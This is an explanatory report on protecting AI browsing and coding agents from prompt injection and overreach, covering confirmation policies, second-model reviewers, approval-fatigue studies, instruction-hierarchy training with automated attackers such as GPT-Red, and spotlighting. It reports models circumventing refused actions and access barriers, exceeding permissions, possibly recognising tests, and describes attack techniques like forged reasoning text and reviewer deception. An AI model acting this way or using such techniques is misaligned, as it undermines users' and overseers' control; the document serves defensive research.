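- Users cannot give network access to code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and programming.
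- On personal accounts, the personal finance feature and shopping agents are unavailable, and ChatGPT blocks other live connections that conflict with the mode's protections.

Lockdown Mode therefore cannot make deep research safer. A user who needs deep research can turn the mode off for a single chat, but that chat then has only the ordinary protections.

Companies that manage their employees' accounts can keep some connected apps running in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI advises them on which to allow. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk, because the app can supply private data for an attacker to steal. Writing to an app is high risk if the administrator cannot be sure who will see the result. Blocking live browsing does not prevent this kind of leak, because a comment on a shared document can carry a secret to an outsider as effectively as a web address can.

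Lockdown Mode also does not restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Planted text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer, and OpenAI says it cannot guarantee that no data will leak. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had bypassed Lockdown Mode through another feature of the ChatGPT application. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

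### Choosing between the options

A developer can let an agent browse freely, check each link, provide only cached pages, or allow only approved sites.

| Option | What it stops | What research it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Free browsing | Nothing; protection depends on the model refusing | None |
| Checked links | Most leaks through addresses made up during the task | Automatic use of very new pages, results pages made for one search, and privately shared documents |
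| Cached pages only | Leaks to websites through browsing | Current prices and availability, breaking news, pages nobody has saved, and anything that requires interaction |
| Approved sites only | Direct requests to any other site, though redirects need a separate check | Following leads to unfamiliar sources, and so most open-ended research |

A list of approved sites is strongest when it is based on the user's request. *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling where an agent's data can go, proposes a rule for writing such lists automatically. If the user names a site, the agent may visit only that site, which is enough to prevent exfiltration, according to the paper. If the user names no site, the rule imposes no list, because the agent normally needs to follow links it finds while working, and a general block would prevent this. Other checks then have to catch addresses that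 do not fit the task.

"Sufficient" is too strong for some sites. If the user names a public forum, an agent that can post there could publish a secret. The claim is much more convincing for a site that strangers cannot read or write to, such as a company's own documentation. Codex's settings suit work limited to sites like these. Developers can restrict it to approved domains and choose which request methods it may use, for example allowing it to fetch pages but not submit data. The domain list matters more than the limit on methods, because an agent can leak a secret through the address of a page it is only fetching.

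The right choice depends mainly on what is in the agent's context. An agent comparing dehumidifiers while logged out has little to leak beyond the request itself, so free browsing poses little privacy risk. Checked links suit an agent that has some personal details in its context but needs the open web. If the context includes a confidential contract or a mailbox, cached pages or a short list of approved sites are safer.

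## Asking the user and checking actions before they happen

An agent restricted to approved web addresses can still order the wrong dehumidifier or email the wrong person. To catch such mistakes, the software has to pause before carrying out the agent's chosen action so that the user or a second model can approve or reject it.

### Which actions need approval

A confirmation policy is a set of rules for when an agent must stop and ask the user. OpenAI wrote one for Operator, a browsing agent it released in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

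| Treatment | Examples from Operator | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do freely | Searching for shoes, going to the checkout page | The user loses little if the agent gets it wrong |
| Ask first | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | The action affects money, data or other people |
| Refuse | Trading stocks, making bank transactions | A mistake could be too costly |

Some vendors use a simpler rule. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that its Work agent asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar default for company agents, which the person who sets up an agent can change.

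A rule like this is easy to enforce when the agent acts through tools that a developer has labelled as reading or writing. It is harder in a browser, where one click may enlarge a photograph and another may place an order. Telling them apart requires interpreting the page, and in current products a model usually does this. Parker writes only that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. When it pauses, it either gets the user's permission or asks the user to complete the step.

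### Operator's safeguards

OpenAI first ran Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to request. The agent made 13 harmful mistakes, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain how it calculated that figure.

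In a larger test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where the policy required it (its recall). In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model, which had 94% recall and asked before every financial transaction in the test. Recall doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

The original Operator also refused 94% of the high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions, that OpenAI wanted it to decline. On sensitive sites such as webmail, a feature called watch mode required the user to supervise the agent. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused until they came back.

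Supervision of this kind has costs. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing the agent Operator on manipulative websites. In the overseen tasks, letting the agent continue counted as approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

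OpenAI also expected confirmations to slow down attackers. In its example, Operator was checking a user's Gmail when it found an email containing a prompt injection. It told the user about a survey "that you requested me to complete" and asked whether to go ahead. The question gave the user a chance to stop the attack, but it also presented the survey as the user's own request. People may be especially easy to mislead this way, because someone who has delegated a task tends to think "Is this done?" rather than "Is this safe?", according to *Are You Sure?* (2026).

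### Automatic checks by a second model

A second model can check far more actions than a user would be willing to review. In Chrome, the planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and a model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether each action serves the user's goal. Like the gating function behind Chrome's origin sets, the critic receives no raw text from the page, only a description of the action. If it vetoes an action, it sends the reason to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated vetoes.

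In the dehumidifier task, the critic would probably block the agent from opening the user's webmail, which has nothing to do with dehumidifiers. It would probably be much less likely to block the agent from choosing an overpriced model because of a planted review, since the user asked it to choose a dehumidifier. The critic cannot see the page, so it cannot check whether the review is genuine or the price is correct. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler. He gives no figures for how often it catches bad actions or blocks good ones.

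OpenAI's Auto-review considers more information but checks fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, which can act freely inside a sandbox. Before Codex acts outside the sandbox, a second agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security rules and the likely effects, then approves or blocks the action. OpenAI's documentation says that visiting a new website in the browser can also trigger a review. Trębacz and colleagues separate the two roles because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

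In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and blocked seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 actions.

OpenAI also tested Auto-review on artificial examples of dangerous actions. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible. It blocked 99.3% of injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included injection attacks that attempted destructive deletions and tampering, it blocked 90.2%, although OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

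Auto-review cannot catch harmful actions that the sandbox already permits. If Codex may edit a folder, for example, it could ruin the files there without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, and that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

Blocking an action also achieves little if the agent finds another way to do the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that began just after Auto-review refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never did. Both models were worse at respecting barriers in the environment itself, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around these in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

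Automatic checkers struggle when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks actions. Anthropic reported that, in real use, the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a much higher miss rate on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Many of those misses were file edits, which the classifier did not check. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks information about the environment.

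### What the confirmation policy changed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 tests of Astra show how much a confirmation policy helps two models of different quality. The tests used realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. It counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments.

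The policy consisted of written instructions telling the model when to pause and get approval. OpenAI ran each model with and without it.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
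| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate. It cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but exfiltration by less than two-fifths. One likely reason is that a purchase is easy to recognise, because it involves a checkout page and a button. A leak can happen during a step that looks like ordinary work, and a model that does not realise it is disclosing anything has no reason to ask the user first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* gives the example of sharing a dashboard too broadly.

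OpenAI does not offer this explanation, but Astra's results fit it. Even without the policy, Astra made few of the mistakes that a confirmation would prevent. Adding the policy further reduced its unauthorised transactions but not its exfiltration, which rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise is probably too small to matter, and OpenAI gives no margins of error for the table.

A confirmation policy therefore helps most when a model would otherwise take obviously important steps without asking. Controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as restricting addresses or tracking where data came from, work better against leaks the model does not recognise. OpenAI also does not say how many extra questions the policy produced, so the table does not show how much it inconvenienced users.

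*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra was only two to three times better than Sol in these workplace tests, while its improvement was much larger in a test resembling the Hugging Face incident. The workplace figure is right when the policy is in place, but without it, Astra's rate was less than a fifth of Sol's. The post also suggests that Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. In simulated coding work, OpenAI found signs of such recognition in the reasoning for 8.83% of Astra's runs and 2.56% of Sol's.

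### Permissions that change during long-running work

A permission can expire while an agent is still working, which matters especially for dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each dot runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can handle recurring work and contact the user by text message, email or Slack. OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots. It tightened the policy after testers, who were also trying prompt injections, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information.

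In one test, OpenAI gave a dot a task and changed the circumstances partway through, for example by withdrawing a permission. The dot behaved correctly in 45 of 49 trials, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In the four failures, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was allowed to do. Seventeen trials is a small sample, and an agent that ignored 16% of explicit permission changes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

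A second test did not tell the dot when its permissions changed. The dot received an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same working environment. Its permissions often differed between tasks, and it had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. It exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of trials with five intervening tasks and in 19.7% with ten.

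OpenAI rated all of these violations as moderate and thinks a reasonable user might not object strongly to them. They included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. Longer chains give an agent more chances to overstep, but when OpenAI counted violations anywhere in the chain, the rate per task rose only from about 1.3% to 1.8%. Even so, a user who gives a dot one job after another should restate important limits instead of expecting it to infer them.

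### How often people approve without reading

Confirmation prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests they examine plans more closely than permission prompts.

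Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them it was measuring whether they would refuse dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

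Anthropic published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with their own money or email. A request to send £200 is also easier to judge than a technical command.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

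Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the seven that went too far. Approval varied by action: 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages and 21% let it announce their travels publicly. For a second group, a model screened the actions and referred ten of them to the participant, including all seven of these. That group still approved 46% of the seven.

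Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome a call to the airport. The simulation also didn't put anyone's real accounts at risk. Still, participants in every group reported a high level of control over the assistant, which suggests that feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a prompt protects someone.

Frequent prompts also drive people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff had given Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effects clear. Repeated approval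 may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines more than growing trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Developers should therefore be cautious about treating repeated approval as a reason to ask less often.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

The simplest remedy is to stop asking about routine actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed within fixed limits and saving prompts for riskier ones. A sandbox or a second model can handle most of the rest, as when prompts fell from 720 to three. Anthropic's classifier hands decisions back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

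Letting users set standing rules worked less well in Yan's study. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed each action individually. Almost 90% of the excessive actions that went through had the participant's approval at the time. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

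An agent can ask the user to approve its plan before a long task, when changing course is easy, and ask again just before an irreversible step, such as payment. Claude Code users are willing to reject plans, which suggests that the first request is useful.

The prompt should also show what will happen. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. An injected note misleads the agent into copying the full invoice rows into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

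They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
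| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last prompt showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the fact that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Ordinary software had recorded these facts, so the prompt did not depend on the agent's account. The reviewer could open the supporting records but still had to decide whether the action violated the restriction.

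Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information may have helped further, but the gain was too uncertain to establish with 80 people. With each of the two fullest prompts, people let through seven of 30 harmful requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than in normal use, which may have kept people alert.

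For a dehumidifier purchase, a prompt built this way would show the model, seller, total price and delivery address, along with a reminder that the user asked only for a comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action, so this prompt would include the seller's cancellation terms. Such a prompt takes longer to read, so it is practical only if the agent rarely asks.

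## Training models to ignore instructions found in web pages

Developers can train a model to continue with the user's task when it reads an instruction planted in a web page. This training is meant to improve the agent's choice of action, whereas approval prompts and second-model checks intervene after the agent has chosen one.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything a tool returns, including the text of a web page. Eric Wallace and others at OpenAI proposed the scheme in 2024. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software labels every input with its level. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one and find a way to finish the task within that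 constraint.

Suppose a review page in the dehumidifier task states that a model the user asked about has been discontinued, and also contains an instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular seller. The agent should mention the discontinuation in its report, because it affects the comparison, but should ignore the instruction. The page's author may know more about dehumidifiers than the user does, but has no authority to decide what the user's report recommends.

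The hierarchy still allows an agent to act on some of what it reads. If a page points to a manual with the full specifications, the agent can open it, because doing so helps with the comparison and conflicts with nothing the user asked for. The decision is harder when a page presents an instruction as a requirement of the task, such as telling buyers they must enter an order number to see the warranty terms. That might be true, so the model has to use its judgement. The hierarchy also does not protect against false prices, because a false price is not an instruction.

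### How training examples teach the hierarchy

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training software reinforces the behaviour that scores well. To teach a model to rank developer instructions above user instructions, OpenAI puts a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, in a high-priority message and an attack in a lower-priority one. A simple program can then check whether the model's answer breaks the rule.

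For web content, Wallace and colleagues adapt tasks that OpenAI already uses to train agents. The software intercepts the result of one tool call and lets an attacker edit part of it. In a browsing task, the attacker changes the text of one website before the model reads it. The model is supposed to ignore the planted instruction and still solve the original task, because if it could score well just by disobeying the page, it might learn to abandon any task that looked suspicious.

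This kind of training needs a large supply of attacks. Developers have commonly taken them from human testers, other language models and real incidents. Wallace and colleagues argue that such collections are too small. A model can overfit to them, learning to resist the patterns they contain while remaining vulnerable to other attacks.

### Deep research's results in 2025

OpenAI created new training data to make its deep research model less susceptible to prompt injections. It then tested the model with attacks that had one of five goals and were planted in either text or images. The table shows attack success rates before and after OpenAI added its safeguards, with the number of attacks in brackets.

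| Attacker's goal | Text, before | Text, after | Images, before | Images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answer a phrase such as "hacked" | 4.04% (198) | 0.00% (197) | 9.38% (32) | 0.00% (39) |
| Make the answer a phrase such as "access granted" | 3.13% (192) | 0.00% (196) | 10.71% (28) | 0.00% (32) |
| Put a random location in the answer | 3.50% (200) | 0.51% (197) | 18.52% (27) | 2.63% (38) |
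| Recommend or advertise a website | 3.05% (197) | 0.00% (197) | 5.41% (37) | 0.00% (35) |
| Do an irrelevant translation | 1.51% (199) | 0.00% (198) | 13.51% (37) | 0.00% (37) |

Across all five goals, text attacks succeeded 30 times out of 986 before the safeguards and once out of 985 afterwards. Image attacks succeeded 18 times out of 161 before and once out of 181 afterwards. Each image test used only 27 to 39 attacks, so the 2.63% in the table represents a single success, and the zeros beside it are weak evidence that the true rate is close to zero.

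Before the safeguards, instructions in images worked better than instructions in text for every goal, which matters for browsing agents that navigate by screenshot. The injection training may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAI says the earlier version also lacked the launched model's other safety training.

OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than the ones in its test. Within four months, Radware reported one, an email theft attack called ShadowLeak that it had refined against the live system.

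### The automated attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

One way to get more varied attacks is to train a model to write them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to indirect injections in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that earlier automated methods had struggled with such injections because attackers have so many different goals that no single grader can recognise every success.

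By December 2025, OpenAI had built an automated attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser. This attacker produced the fake resignation letter described earlier. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across that text and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses these to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version.

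OpenAI gave several reasons for training the attacker with reinforcement learning. A harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, can take many steps, and reinforcement learning can handle the fact that the attacker may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. The method also resembles how human attackers improve through trial and error, and the attacker gets stronger as OpenAI's underlying models do. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

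OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. In December it gave all Atlas users a model trained this way. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. If it sees a new attack technique in real use, it can add that technique to the same process.

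OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. This advantage over outsiders makes OpenAI more likely to find a weakness first. However, the December post gave no before-and-after success rates, so it doesn't show how much the new model helped.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a more general attacker. OpenAI trained it through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other. Each round works as follows:

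1. The software picks a task and one of several defending models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red tests and revises its attack against the defender, then submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. GPT-Red then earns nothing.
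5. The software inserts a valid attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
7. The training software updates both models.

When the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Wallace and colleagues saw its success rate against a defender fall and recover repeatedly during training. In a smaller experiment, they found that self-play produced a more robust defender than training against attackers that did not learn, and did so faster, but they measured only direct injections.

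Training an attacker and a defender together is difficult because developers have to optimise several properties of both at once, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. In OpenAI's early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The company therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that its attacker, GPT-Red, had to look for each one's weakness.

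OpenAI can train the model it releases on GPT-Red's attacks without including that model in the self-play. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and it had used earlier versions of the attacker on several previous models. According to OpenAI's post *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use its skills.

In a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Part of that lead probably comes from being able to practise on the defender, since GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without such practice and did much better with it. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

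GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red also found an attack in which planted text imitates a model's own reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same kind of attack, which fits their finding that models can give more weight to how a passage sounds than to its label. In OpenAI's direct-injection tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

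### Scores on OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to test its models as well as train them. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79%, which cut the attack success rate by a factor of about 18. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

These scores are averages over individual attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying has a better than 0.21% chance of succeeding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that the scores do not give the probability of a breach in a real product. OpenAI's tests also leave out the safeguards around the model, which could stop some attacks that succeed against the model alone.

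A model's size or generation doesn't reliably predict its resistance. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect attacks, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October defense score for GPT-6 Sol was 97.13%. If OpenAI used the same test, attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded almost 14 times as often as attacks on Astra. Anyone assessing a product therefore needs to know which model it runs.

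OpenAI retired two older injection tests when it released Astra because recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum to show further progress. One test, Connectors, planted known attacks in the output of connected services. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that scores on it rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. The other, Search and Function-Calling, used stronger attacks. GPT-5.1 scored 42.3% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.0%, which still left some room for improvement in July. OpenAI did not publish Astra's score on this second test before retiring it.

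GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on Connectors, but GPT-Red could still attack it successfully. The score showed only that the model could resist attacks OpenAI already knew about. An attacker that keeps learning provides a more demanding test, but the scores are harder to compare across models because the attacker may change from one model to the next.

### The case for training and its limits

Trained resistance applies to every page the agent reads, without an extra approval step or a list of trusted sites. It comes with the model, so developers do not have to add it to each feature. Training can also reduce harms that access limits do not prevent, such as the agent recommending the wrong dehumidifier because of an instruction planted in a web page.

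Resistance to malicious instructions is less valuable if a model gains it by refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected. It attributes the gains to better resistance rather than to such refusals.

Training does not guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Wallace and colleagues still described robustness as far from solved after training GPT-5.6. A released model also stays the same until its developer updates it, so attackers can keep probing it for weaknesses. If an agent has access to a user's bank account, even a rare failure could be expensive.

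Models may also overfit to GPT-Red, because OpenAI trains them on GPT-Red's attacks and also uses GPT-Red to produce its headline scores. The indirect test uses scenarios that differ from those in training, but a model could do well by learning patterns in GPT-Red's attacks and still fail against an attacker who uses different ones.

Wallace and colleagues addressed part of this concern by keeping some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and one type of work, agentic coding. GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on all of these tests, with a high of 89%. Training therefore helped with unfamiliar and harder material, but less than the 96.23% score might suggest.

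Those attacks still came from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition. After correcting a grading error, they found that the model had resisted all of them. This is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond GPT-Red's style of attack. But the attacks were a fixed set, so the people who wrote them could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

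OpenAI tested Astra against attackers whose attacks it had not used in training. Some could change their approach during a conversation, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, but these were jailbreak tests, so they provide little direct evidence about instructions on web pages. The security company Gray Swan tested indirect injection and found that at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

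A model with a good average score can still have a weakness, as another OpenAI test shows. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task but let them reach only a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, despite scoring 96.23% against GPT-Red, while Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in normal use.

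Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red was trained less on images and on attacks that unfold over several turns. It can also usually change only one tool result, or a small set of files, in each task. Its scores therefore do not measure how a research agent would respond to a dozen pages planted by the same attacker, all supporting the same false claim.

Newer models can also be less resistant to attacks than earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported weaker jailbreak resistance in these models, released in November 2026, and adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. The decline did not concern injection, but it is a reason to repeat the tests on each new model before giving it the same access as the last.

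## Marking and filtering web content before the model acts on it

Most teams that build an agent cannot retrain the model inside it, but they can change what the model reads. Their software can mark web text as outside material, or run a classifier over each page and hold back pages that look malicious.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting alters untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the instructions it should follow. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tests three versions. In each, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey any text that carries it.

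- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking spreads a symbol through the text, for example in place of every space. A dehumidifier review might reach the model as "The^tank^is^small".
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, warning the model not to obey the document barely lowered the attack success rate, and delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the model was summarising, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not harm the model's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding did because GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 mostly decoded the text correctly.

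Those models date from 2023 and the attack was simple. *AgentShield* (2026) tested spotlighting on newer agents that use tools, with 512 runs per model in each condition. It reports that the effect varied by model and in one case spotlighting increased attack success.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Google's researchers inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. They found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to react to it. If they are right, spotlighting works partly by disrupting the planted instruction, as well as by showing the model where the text came from. They expected the defence to work poorly in some languages.

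### Why marking is only advice

Spotlighting is a weaker protection than a database's parameterised queries because the model can still act on the marked text. Chrome uses spotlighting, which Parker describes only as directing the model to "strongly prefer" instructions from the user and developer over those on the page.

An attacker who learns a developer's delimiters can forge them, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting. They suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker is five characters long, with each character picked at random from a set of 30, an attacker has one chance in 24.3 million of guessing it. But persuasive text can influence a model even when the marking is intact.

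Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as the callers' voices. Engineers moved the signals to different frequencies, which stopped speech from triggering them by accident, but some people still imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. The telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel, but Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to give current language models one.

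### What content classifiers read and when they run

A content classifier gives each page a score, and the software flags any page that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages.

The classifier's input matters because a web page has several forms, which contain different content. The page's HTML code includes comments and hidden fields that visitors never see. An agent may instead read simplified text in Markdown format, or the accessibility tree, a structured description that browsers produce for screen readers. A screenshot contains only what is visible, including text inside images.

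*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on the same pages in three text forms and as screenshots. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best text form. Counting a flag in any of the three text forms raised this to 87.7%, but would also combine the false alarms from all three. GPT-5.4 nano classified 75% of pages correctly in its best text form but only 59% from screenshots, where guessing would have scored 50%.

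Some classifiers also take the user's task as input. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one called WARD, which processes the task, a screenshot and the HTML together. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark in which detectors largely failed on attacks that contained no explicit instruction or that altered an image too subtly for a person to notice.

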